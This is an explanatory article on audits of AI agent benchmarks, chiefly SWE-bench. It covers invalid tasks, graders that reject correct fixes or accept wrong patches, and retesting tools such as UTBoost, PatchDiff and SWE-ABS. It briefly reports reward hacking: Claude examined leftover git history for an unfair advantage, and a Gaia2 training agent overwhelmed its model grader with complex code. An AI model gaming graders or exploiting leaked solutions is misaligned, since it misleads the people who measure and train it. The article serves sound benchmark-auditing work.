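# Audits of public AI agent benchmarks that found invalid and exploitable tasks

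## What an agent benchmark is and how its tasks go wrong

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems that act over many steps, for example by reading files, running commands, browsing websites or editing code. When the system stops, a program scores the result. Well-known benchmarks cover software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and command-line work. The headline figure is usually the percentage of tasks a system completed. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such benchmarks the de facto measure of the most advanced AI and say they guide which models people choose, invest in and deploy.

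Since 2024, several groups have audited the tasks and scoring programs of public AI agent benchmarks. They found tasks that nobody could fairly solve, scoring programs that accepted wrong work, and shortcuts that earned full marks without any work.

### The parts of a task

An agent task typically has four parts. The *instruction* describes what the agent should achieve. The *environment* is the workspace, usually a container (an isolated software environment that starts from the same state each time) with the files and tools the task needs. The *reference solution* is a known correct answer, which the agent should not see. The *grader* is the tests, script, matching rule or judging model that decides whether the task counts as done. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists these four parts for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line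 tasks, and *SkillsBench* (2026) has the same four. Many researchers call the grader a "verifier" and the reference solution an "oracle".

Software called the harness sets up the environment, gives the agent the instruction, lets it work, and then runs the grader. The grader normally examines the final state of the environment and ignores the agent's account of what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the grader checks whether a reservation exists in the database. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, evaluators often give it several attempts, called trials, at each task.

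The reference solution shows that the task is solvable and that the grader works. *FACET* (2026), which describes a system for generating command-line tasks, requires the grader to return 0 on an untouched environment and 1 after the reference solution has run. These two checks are easy to run and catch many broken tasks. But they test the grader on only two inputs, and an agent may submit anything.

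### SWE-bench as a model case

Several of the audits examine SWE-bench or a subset of it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a project file *issues* there to report bugs or request features. A programmer with a fix submits a *pull request*, a bundle of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Pull requests often include new tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

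Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files, which left 11,407 candidates. In each candidate, the changes to test files supplied the grader's tests, and the remaining changes became the gold patch, the human-written fix that serves as the reference solution. The issue text became the instruction, and the code before the fix became the environment.

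Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch. *Fail-to-pass* tests, which fail before the fix and pass after it, check whether a patch resolves the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both times, check that the patch has not broken something else. The researchers discarded candidates that would not install or run, and those without a fail-to-pass test. That left 2,294 tasks, more than half of them from two projects, the web framework Django (850) and the algebra system SymPy (386).

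An agent working on one of these tasks gets the issue and the code. It does not get the tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) points out. When the agent finishes, the harness resets the project to its original state, installs it, adds the test files, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, with no partial credit. A test with no recorded result counts as a failure.

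The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. In 60% of tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the agent fixed the issue. A programmer wrote that test to accompany one particular fix, but SWE-bench also uses it to grade other fixes that might work.

Jimenez and colleagues foresaw part of the difficulty. If a test calls a function that the original fix introduced, a solver would have to guess the function's name, so they removed tasks whose test logs showed naming errors. But tests can also require other details that the solver isn't told about.

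### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a meaningful score and builds a checklist on them. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. *Outcome validity* means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent did the task. A task that fails either condition is invalid, because its score does not show whether the agent has the ability.

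Outcome validity and task validity can each fail in two ways. When outcome validity fails, the grader either rejects a correct solution (a *false rejection*) or accepts a wrong or empty one (a *false acceptance*). Many papers call these "false negatives" and "false positives". When task validity fails, either a capable agent cannot solve the task or an incapable one can.

A small invented task shows all four. The instruction is to write a script that reads a file of orders and prints each customer's total spending in euros, leaving out cancelled orders. The environment contains Python and a sample file. The reference solution is a ten-line script. The grader runs the agent's script on a second, hidden file and checks that the totals are numerically right. Each row below describes one change to this task.

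| Change | Consequence | Condition broken | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader compares the printed text character by character and expects "40.50" | A correct script that prints "40.5" fails | Outcome validity (false rejection) | Lowers them |
| The hidden file contains no cancelled orders | A script that ignores cancellations passes | Outcome validity (false acceptance) | Raises them |
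| Some hidden orders are in dollars, and only the reference script contains the exchange rate that the grader expects | A capable agent fails unless it guesses the rate | Task validity | Lowers them |
| The reference script sits in a folder that the agent can read | An agent that cannot program copies the script and passes | Task validity | Raises them |

All four faulty versions would pass the two checks in *FACET*, because doing nothing still scores 0 and the reference script still scores 1. In the copying case, the copied script is correct and the grader correctly accepts it, so the fault is in the environment. A task is called exploitable if an agent can score on it without doing the work. The exchange rate case shows a different, common fault. The task is underspecified, meaning that its description omits something that the grader requires and a solver could not reasonably infer.

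Real tasks go wrong in similar ways. In one SWE-bench task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that the library ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with exact wording, including version numbers, so it would wrongly reject a sensible fix. The issue never mentions a warning, and the developers chose the wording in a pull request discussion that the agent cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

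*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error in a task from the plotting library seaborn. The task is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in either of its two inputs, x and y. The original test covers only a case where both inputs have missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the resulting lengths differed. The patch passed the test but fails when only x has missing values.

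As an example of a task validity problem, Zhu and colleagues cite τ-bench, in which an agent plays a customer-service representative. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rule and refuse. An agent that returns nothing also passes these tasks, even though it hasn't read the rules. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by examining the git history (the log of past code changes) left from earlier trials.

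Faulty tasks can have a large effect on a score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. A researcher at the company then found a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks whose random elements made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, the model scored 95%. Anthropic also introduced a less restrictive agent set-up at the same time, which may account for some of the 53-point gain.

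Flaws in tasks can also change how models rank. The evaluation organisation METR found tasks that told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

Errors in opposite directions do not simply cancel. Suppose an agent truly solves a share $p$ of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share $r$ of correct solutions and accepts a share $a$ of wrong ones. The reported score is then

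$$s = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)a.$$

If $r$ = 10% and $a$ = 15%, an agent that truly solves 60% of tasks scores exactly 60%, even though the grader misjudges 12 of every 100 tasks. An agent that solves 10% scores 22.5%, and one that solves 90% scores 82.5%. False acceptances therefore raise weak agents' scores most, while false rejections lower strong agents' scores most. Even a perfect agent would score only 90% because of false rejections. When SWE-bench appeared, the best model resolved 1.96% of its issues, so overly strict tests would have had little visible effect on the results. By the time Anthropic wrote its guide, leading models had scored above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's screened subset, and bad tasks made up a larger share of the unsolved tasks. The formula also treats $a$ as fixed, which makes the benchmark look more reliable than it is, because an agent that looks for loopholes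 will raise $a$.

### How auditors look for flaws

An audit is a systematic search for invalid tasks in an existing benchmark. The main audits use four methods, and each finds some kinds of faults better than other kinds.

In human re-annotation, people with the relevant skill review the tasks. OpenAI had professional software developers read SWE-bench issues alongside their tests and rate how badly each was flawed. This method is well suited to finding underspecified instructions and overly strict tests, because a reviewer can see when a test requires something the issue never mentions. The ratings depend on judgement, and reviewers can disagree about what a competent solver should have inferred.

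Another method is to add tests. Yu and colleagues had a language model write new tests, ran them on the gold patch and on patches that SWE-bench had already accepted, and inspected by hand the cases where an accepted patch behaved differently from the gold patch. A failing test is stronger evidence that a patch is wrong than someone's opinion. But the method examines only accepted patches, so it can't be used to count the good patches that the benchmark rejected.

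In a checklist review, auditors go through a benchmark's design item by item, checking, for example, whether the agent can reach the answers or whether old files remain from one task to the next. Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments to measure the effect of the problems they found. A checklist covers the environment and the harness as well as the tests, and a single entry may describe a fault in the whole benchmark without giving the number of tasks it spoils.

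The last method is to search for exploits. The auditor, or an AI system working for the auditor, tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks, as Wang and colleagues did. A working exploit proves that the benchmark can be exploited, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it can't be. The method also doesn't detect graders that reject correct solutions.

### The same parts in training

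These audits matter directly to people who train models, because a training environment has much the same parts as a benchmark: a task, a workspace and a grader. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent learns by repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The grader's score is that reward. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, and report that the same tasks can be used for training and for benchmarking. One interviewee, at a company that builds these tasks, estimated that demand for them is 10 to 20 times as high for training as for benchmarks.

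Some training tasks copy SWE-bench closely. *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives a reward of 1 if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests succeed and 0 otherwise. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, reports that the environments used to train the model included more than 10,000 for software engineering. The reference solution is the part of a task most likely to be missing. Pi and colleagues left it out of the training tasks they generated because they considered correct solutions too hard to produce without human checking.

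A false acceptance inflates the score in a benchmark, but in training it rewards whatever the model did to pass and makes the model more likely to do it again. This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI assistants, reports an example from training an agent with the benchmark's grader as the reward. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model doing part of the grading and led it to pass bad work. Adding a style check stopped this.

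Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment. The market for these environments remains largely closed to outsiders, but independent researchers can look for the same vulnerability to reward hacking in public benchmarks.

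## OpenAI's 2024 re-annotation of SWE-bench

In August 2024 OpenAI published the first large human audit of an agent benchmark. The company was using SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models, to help measure whether a model could do software engineering without human help. Impossible tasks would make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it is. In its own testing, the company had noticed three problems. Some tests were unrelated to the issue or so specific that they could reject correct fixes. Many issue descriptions were vague. Some environments were hard to set up reliably, so tests failed regardless of what the agent did.

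To fix the environments, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators built a new harness that runs each task in a container. OpenAI also had people read the tasks to find the unfair tests and vague descriptions.

### How the annotators worked

OpenAI had 93 software developers experienced in Python label a random sample of 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. Three developers labelled each task separately. OpenAI's engineers had first labelled 50 tasks with particular care, and prospective annotators had to pass a test based on these. Annotators did not have to know a project beforehand, but they had time to study its code. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating such labelling, estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours.

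The full rubric is in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. Annotators rated how well the issue text specified the problem, imagining an experienced engineer who had the text and the code but could not ask for clarification. They could not follow external links or read the discussion below the issue, because an agent would see neither. They then studied the gold patch and the tests, and rated whether every reasonable solution would pass. Both ratings were on a scale from 0 to 3, and annotators had to justify each in at least 100 characters.

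| Severity | Issue description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | All possible solutions pass |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible interpretation | Most correct solutions pass, though unusual ones may fail |
| 2 | The text is vague, and it is unclear what a solution would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | The request is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or look for something other than what the issue is about |

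Annotators also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix, recorded whether the task had any other major problem, and rated their own confidence. As instructed, they opened the original pull request, which contains the fix, before rating the issue text. Knowing the fix may have made some vague descriptions seem clearer than they were.

OpenAI treated ratings of 2 and 3 as severe. It removed a task if any of the three annotators gave a severe rating on either scale or reported another major problem. OpenAI chose this rule because annotators can easily miss a fault, and accepted that the rule would also discard some good tasks.

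### A worked example: scikit-learn-14520

OpenAI's rubric uses the scikit-learn task with the ignored `copy` setting, described in the previous section, as its example of a severity of 2 for the issue description and 3 for the tests. The issue is that one function of `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns documents into lists of numbers for machine learning, always behaves as if `copy` were off. The user who reported it linked to two lines of code and asked whether they had missed something.

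An engineer could reasonably make the function obey the setting, or decide that the behaviour was intended and correct the documentation. The scikit-learn developers instead kept the setting for the time being and made the function raise a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed in a later version.

The hidden test creates a vectorizer, gives it some documents, switches `copy` on and checks for that warning. A patch that makes the setting work raises no warning, so it fails. An engineer who guessed that a warning was needed would still have to match the developers' exact wording, which gives version 0.22 as the start of the deprecation and 0.24 as the end of backward compatibility.

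Both severe ratings come from the same mismatch between the issue and the test. The test would be fair if the issue specified the warning and its wording, or if the test accepted other sensible fixes. A vague issue description makes almost any specific test look unfair, so tasks with one kind of flag should often have the other.

### What the audit found

OpenAI's annotators flagged 38.3% of the 1,699 tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed these tasks and those with other major problems, 68.3% in total. The two flagged shares add up to 99.4%, which exceeds the share removed by 31.1 percentage points, so at least 31.1% of the tasks must have had both flags.

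About 540 tasks remained after the re-annotation. OpenAI released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random. It intended the new set to replace the original benchmark. It also published the individual annotations, which other researchers have since reused.

Long tasks were much less likely than short ones to be included in SWE-bench Verified. The annotators estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks, or about 377 of the 1,699, would take more than an hour. OpenAI tried to include as many of these as possible, but only 45 are in the new set. That is about 12%, compared with roughly 37% of shorter tasks. A longer fix involves more decisions, and a test can depend on any of them.

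In the Epoch AI report *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) describe the benchmark as a somewhat biased sample of real programming. It favours clearly written issues with well-defined solutions, while working engineers often get vague requests. The annotators estimated that 39% of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour.

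### What the removal rule does to the percentages

OpenAI's rule suits its purpose, which was to produce a set of tasks that are very likely to be fair. It is less suitable for estimating how many of the original tasks were unfair, because the share of flagged tasks grows with the number of annotators. If each annotator flags a share $q$ of the tasks, and the three do so independently, the share with at least one flag is

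$$1 - (1 - q)^3.$$

If each of three annotators independently had a 27% chance of flagging a task's tests, at least one would flag them in about 61% of tasks (1 − 0.73³ ≈ 0.61), which matches the published figure. For the issue descriptions, a chance of just under 15% gives the published 38.3%. With five annotators per task and the same 27% chance, 79% of tasks would have had their tests flagged.

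Annotators flagged the same tasks more often than chance would predict. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which presents an automated labelling tool, uses only tasks on which all three annotators agreed whether a rating was severe. Its data include 321 tasks whose tests all three had faulted and 61 whose descriptions all three had faulted, or 18.9% and 3.6% of the 1,699 annotated tasks. If the flags had been statistically independent, these shares would have been only about 2% and 0.3%. The annotators were therefore responding in part to real differences between tasks.

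Even so, the annotators disagreed a great deal. Oliva and colleagues measured agreement in the released labels with Krippendorff's α, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They reported 0.41 for the tests and, in different parts of the paper, 0.24 and 0.21 for the issue descriptions. Researchers commonly want at least 0.67 before they rely on labels.

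Oliva and colleagues had similar trouble when they applied the rubric themselves. Seven software engineering researchers spent a week studying OpenAI's labels, then seven weeks labelling 840 tasks from another collection. Two people labelled each task, and they met regularly to discuss conflicts. Their weekly agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 on issue descriptions and from about 0 to 0.39 on tests. They concluded that developers differ about what makes an issue clear or a test adequate.

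A majority vote would be a natural alternative to OpenAI's rule, but nobody appears to have published its result for all 1,699 tasks. Oliva and colleagues took majority votes on only 110 tasks and did not report what share failed. The published figures do allow an estimate. Krippendorff's α is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the share of annotator pairs that disagreed about a task and $D_e$ is the share that would disagree by chance. If annotators flag a share $f$ of tasks on average, $D_e$ is approximately $2f(1-f)$.

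For the tests, 38.9% of tasks had no flags and 18.9% had three, so the annotators split on the remaining 42.2%. When three annotators split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement $D_o$ is about 0.28. With α = 0.41, the expected disagreement $D_e$ must be about 0.48 and the average flag rate $f$ about 39%. The equation also allows 61%, but that is too high to fit the other counts. For the average to be 39%, about 19% of tasks must have had exactly two flags. Together with the 18.9% that had three, this means a majority of annotators flagged about 38% of tasks.

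The table below compares these estimates with what independent flagging would have produced. The ranges allow for rounding in α and for the two values published for issue descriptions. They also assume that Oliva and colleagues computed α on the split between severe and minor ratings, as they did for their own labels.

| Annotators who flagged the task | Issue description, from the labels | Issue description, if independent | Tests, from the labels | Tests, if independent |
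|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 38.3% | 38% | 61.1% | 61% |
| At least two | 11–15% (estimate) | 6% | 35–41% (estimate) | 18% |
| All three | 3.6% | 0.3% | 18.9% | 2% |

The rule for combining annotators' ratings matters most for underspecification. Roughly two-thirds of the tasks that OpenAI counted as underspecified had a severe rating from only one annotator, while most of the tasks flagged for unfair tests had severe ratings from at least two. Leaving aside other major problems, a majority rule would have removed between 35% and 56% of all tasks instead of 68.3%, depending on how much the two kinds of flag overlapped.

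Language models' judgments also differ from the single-annotator labels. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which describes a collection of more than 32,000 programming tasks, reports a trial in which eight model configurations judged issue descriptions using a prompt based on OpenAI's rubric. The configurations flagged between 5% and 24% of the descriptions that at least one annotator had rated severe. These low rates could mean that the models missed real ambiguities, or that many of the labels reflect a single annotator's objection.

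The unanimous labels look much more reliable. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) identified 112 removed tasks in which all three annotators had faulted the tests but found the issue clear and reported no other major problem. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge whether the tests required unstated details. Both models flagged 65 of the 67 tasks that had been held back while the method was developed.

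Annotators also missed some faults. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* had two reviewers check the unanimously labelled tasks, and it removed 148 from its data on tests because annotators had passed a test that required an unstated error message or, in some cases, because the reviewers could not agree. Annotators had correctly rejected the same kind of test in other tasks, such as one from the web framework Django whose description calls for phasing out a template feature called `length_is` but omits the warning text that the test requires. OpenAI's removal rule therefore did not guarantee a clean set, and later audits found unfair tests among the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept.

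Other benchmark builders have adopted OpenAI's procedure and removed smaller shares of their tasks than OpenAI did. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages other than Python, had two annotators label each of 2,456 candidates and then agree on a joint label, and it removed 34%. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app development, removed 25% of 541 candidates after a similar review on the 0-to-3 scale. The different rules may explain part of why these shares were smaller, but the projects and the earlier filtering steps also differed.

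### GPT-4o's higher score

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as on the original SWE-bench. It resolved 16% of the original tasks with Agentless, the best of the open-source scaffolds that OpenAI tested, and 33.2% of the Verified tasks with the same scaffold. (A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.) In the leaderboard data that Aggarwal and Hu analysed, the best submissions were from December 2025 and resolved 396 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 79%.

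Agents could score higher on a filtered benchmark simply because the remaining tasks are easier. To check this, OpenAI grouped tasks by the annotators' time estimates and compared scores within each group. If SWE-bench Verified only had a larger share of quick tasks, the overall score would rise while scores within each group stayed about the same. OpenAI saw this pattern in SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its makers designed to be easier. In SWE-bench Verified, scores also rose within the groups, as they should if the filter had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty. The rise was clearest in the two quickest groups, which contain most of the tasks.

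A rough calculation supports OpenAI's larger point. Tasks that take under an hour made up 77.8% of the original benchmark and 91% of the new one. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, this change alone would have raised its score only from 16% to about 19%.

The remaining tasks may also have been easier within each group, because the time categories are broad and annotators estimated the time on the assumption that someone had already clarified the requirements. The estimates are also uncertain. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by METR in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes.

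The size of the fixes also suggests that the filter favoured easier tasks. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that gold patches averaged 78 lines in tasks whose tests every annotator faulted, and 14 lines in tasks whose tests every annotator accepted. Selecting so strongly for small changes probably made the tasks somewhat easier within each time category too. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between groups.

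The scores also show that many of the removed tasks could be solved. If GPT-4o had solved none of them, its 16% would have come entirely from the surviving 31.7% of tasks, and it would have scored about 50% on those rather than the 33.2% it did score. If the 500 tasks are representative of all the surviving tasks, GPT-4o must have resolved about 8% of the removed ones.

Some of those successes may have come from memorised solutions or lenient tests, but a simpler explanation is that many of the flagged tasks could still be solved. Under the rubric, a severity of 2 means that some reasonable solutions may fail, so an agent that happens to choose the same solution as the original developers will still pass. The 68.3% therefore includes many tasks that were unfair to some solutions but not impossible, as well as some that only one annotator considered unfair.

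### Tests that accept wrong solutions

The annotators searched mainly for tests that were too strict. The questions about tests in OpenAI's rubric come under the heading "False Negatives" and concern whether correct solutions would pass. They cover tests that wrong solutions could pass only in the description of severity 3, where "too narrow/broad" includes both faults. An annotator who noticed such a test could also answer "yes" to a separate question about other major problems and explain the fault in an optional text field. OpenAI's example of another major problem is tests that an agent could easily game.

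Few annotators would have found such faults by following the instructions. A reviewer can spot an overly strict test by comparing it with the issue description, but has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass in order to find a weak one. In the seaborn task from the previous section, the test accepts the faulty patch, but an annotator could still correctly rate it 0 because every correct solution also passes.

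A good second rating from OpenAI's annotators meant that the tests did not unfairly reject correct patches, but it gave little assurance that they would catch incorrect ones. Oliva and colleagues and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* can obscure this by calling the rating "test coverage", which programmers normally use to mean how much of a program's behaviour its tests check. Later studies that retested accepted patches found that many were wrong.

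The annotation could not address contamination either. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public GitHub projects, and OpenAI acknowledged that models trained on internet text had probably seen those projects. A model may already know the solution to a task with a clear issue and a fair test, and an annotator could not tell this from the issue or the test.

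## Studies that retested patches SWE-bench had accepted

OpenAI's annotators looked mainly for tests that reject good patches, while several research groups have looked for wrong patches that pass. These groups take patches that SWE-bench has accepted, test them more thoroughly and count the failures. Researchers call a patch that passes the benchmark's tests *plausible*, whether or not it is correct. Estimates of the share of plausible patches that are wrong range from about 1% to 31%, partly because the studies examined different agents and used different standards of correctness.

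### An early check by hand

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined the patches of one agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4, which led the SWE-bench leaderboard at the time. The benchmark credited it with 286 solved tasks, and the test logs confirmed a full pass for 251 of them. Three of the researchers independently compared these 251 patches with the gold patches. They concluded that 78 patches (31.08%) had passed only because the tests were weak: 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. For another 82 (32.67%), the issue or the comments below it already contained the solution. They counted the remaining 91 as correct.

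The agent originally scored 12.47%. The paper gives a corrected score of 3.97% if only the 91 patches count as correct, or 5.49% if the 35 patches without a confirmed pass also count.

Both figures are probably too low. A solution in the issue makes a task easier, but the resulting patch may still be right. The researchers also assumed that agents see the comments, whereas OpenAI told its annotators that agents do not. Changing a different file from the one the developers changed is not in itself an error either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches, some of which changed different places from the developers' fixes.

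One of the paper's examples of an incorrect patch is doubtful. The task was to let programmers reverse an ordered set, which Django stores as the keys of a dictionary. The researchers objected that the agent's patch reversed only the keys, while the gold patch reversed the whole dictionary. But in Python, reversing a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described do the same thing. Such mistakes are easy to make when comparing code by eye, and later studies ran the code instead.

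### UTBoost

Yu and colleagues built UTBoost to find weak tests automatically. It works in four steps:

1. It collects patches from the public leaderboards that pass a task's original tests.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the issue, the original tests and the project's file structure. It chooses files where new tests would belong, narrows the choice to particular functions and lines, and writes the tests. It does the writing 61 times per task, with varying amounts of randomness.
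3. The new tests run on the project twice, once with the gold patch and once with the agent's patch.
4. If the results differ, two of the researchers study the tests and the patches and agree on whether the original tests were insufficient.

"UTBoost: Rigorous Evaluation of Coding Agents on SWE-Bench" found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite (7.7%). The two sets overlap, so these were 36 different tasks. When the accepted patches for these tasks were retested with stronger tests, 92 of 584 failed on Verified (15.7%) and 170 of 599 failed on Lite (28.4%).

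UTBoost caught the faulty curve-fitting patch from the seaborn task described earlier by adding a test with values missing only from x. The patch can also fit the wrong curve without raising an error or warning, which is a worse fault. It removes missing values from x and y separately, so if one of five points has no x value and another has no y value, it keeps four of each but pairs some x values with the wrong y values.

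UTBoost's total of 345 wrongly accepted patches (169 on Verified and 176 on Lite) also includes patches that passed because of a fault in the harness. SWE-bench uses a program called a log parser to determine which tests passed from the text they print, and the parser often misread that text. In one Django task, a test printed its name on one line and a description with the result on the next, and the parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Such errors can make the harness miss a failure. Yu and colleagues' corrected parser changed the recorded tests for more than half of the tasks in each set, but changed the verdict on only 79 Verified patches and 64 Lite patches.

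Some patches failed both the new tests and the corrected parser's check. The published totals imply the following split:

| How the error came to light | Verified | Lite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests only | 90 | 112 | 202 |
| Corrected parser only | 77 | 6 | 83 |
| Both | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| All wrongly accepted patches | 169 | 176 | 345 |

Nearly half of the errors on Verified therefore needed no new tests to fix.

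The corrections lowered the average agent's score by less than one percentage point on Verified and a little over one on Lite. Because many agents had similar scores, this still changed 11 of 45 ranks on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, followed by an agent called devlo with 54.2%, but the corrections lowered both to 53.6%.

The 26 tasks are a minimum, because UTBoost can expose a gap only if some agent has already submitted a patch that takes advantage of it. It could not be used on the 18.4% of Verified tasks that no agent had solved.

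### PatchDiff

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, retested 877 patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified and that the benchmark had accepted. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. The researchers first ran all of each project's existing test files and found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' own patch passed. They repeated these tests to exclude unstable ones and ignored tests of coding style.

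In one of these cases, an agent had to make Django save session data in an older format. Its patch passed the official tests, but an existing Django function could not read the data the patch produced. The test for that function was in a file that SWE-bench did not run. Failures like this are strong evidence of an error, because the project's developers wrote the tests to protect behaviour they wanted to keep. Counting these failures lowered the three agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

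For the second check, the researchers built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for differences in behaviour between two patches. It finds functions that the patches affect, gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. It runs each test 20 times on both patches and keeps the test only if one patch always passes and the other fails at least once. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of these, 215 had passed the full developer test suite.

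A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

A clear error appeared in a patch for the algebra system SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy wrongly rejected some ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrected the check for imaginary coordinates, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would then accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

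Two of the four correct patches differed from the gold patch only because the gold patch included changes unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used invalid input, for which the program has no defined behaviour.

In the uncertain cases, the issue usually did not specify which behaviour was correct. One issue was about the plotting library Matplotlib failing to save certain figures to a file because of an attached object called the canvas. The agent's patch left the canvas empty when a figure was reloaded, which is a common solution. The gold patch kept the canvas available, but the issue did not specify whether it should be.

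If the 77 patches are representative, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches outside the 260 failed the developers' tests, which brings the total to about 97 of 877, or 11%. Allowing for the small sample, the range is roughly 8% to 14%. If all the uncertain patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. The researchers estimate that wrong patches raised the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 points (6.2 in their abstract).

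### SWE-ABS

Boxi Yu, UTBoost's first author, also led a more aggressive project, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which looks for gaps in the tests without waiting for an agent's incorrect patch to reveal them.

Their first stage looks for code that the tests never run. GPT-5 writes new tests based on the issue, the gold patch and the original tests. It then reviews the new tests and loosens any that require details only the gold patch would satisfy, such as an exact error message. Next, a program traces which lines in the same function or class influence the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of these lines, GPT-5 writes more tests to reach them.

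A test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right, so the second stage uses deliberately wrong patches. GPT-5 writes up to two altered versions of each gold patch that should be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three separate model judgments decides whether each version behaves differently from the gold patch. If a version behaves differently but passes the new tests, the model adds a test to catch it. If a version behaves the same but fails the new tests, they are too strict, and the model loosens them.

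One task from the astronomy library Astropy required a file reader to recognise the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. A deliberately wrong version recognised only "NO" and "no". It passed all the existing tests because none of them included "No".

Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from its 30 highest-scoring agents. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The rejected patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. All 30 agents changed rank, but the old and new rankings were still fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings).

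The first batch of tests caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 10.34 points. Adding tests that target missed lines brought the drop to 11.30 points, and adding tests that target deliberately wrong patches brought it to 14.56.

The researchers also retested accepted patches for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and rejected at least one patch in 97 tasks (64.7%). They sampled only tasks that some agent had solved, so this share is not directly comparable with the 50.2% for Verified. The result still shows that a benchmark can have weak tests even if it is difficult for agents.

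### Different retests of the same agents

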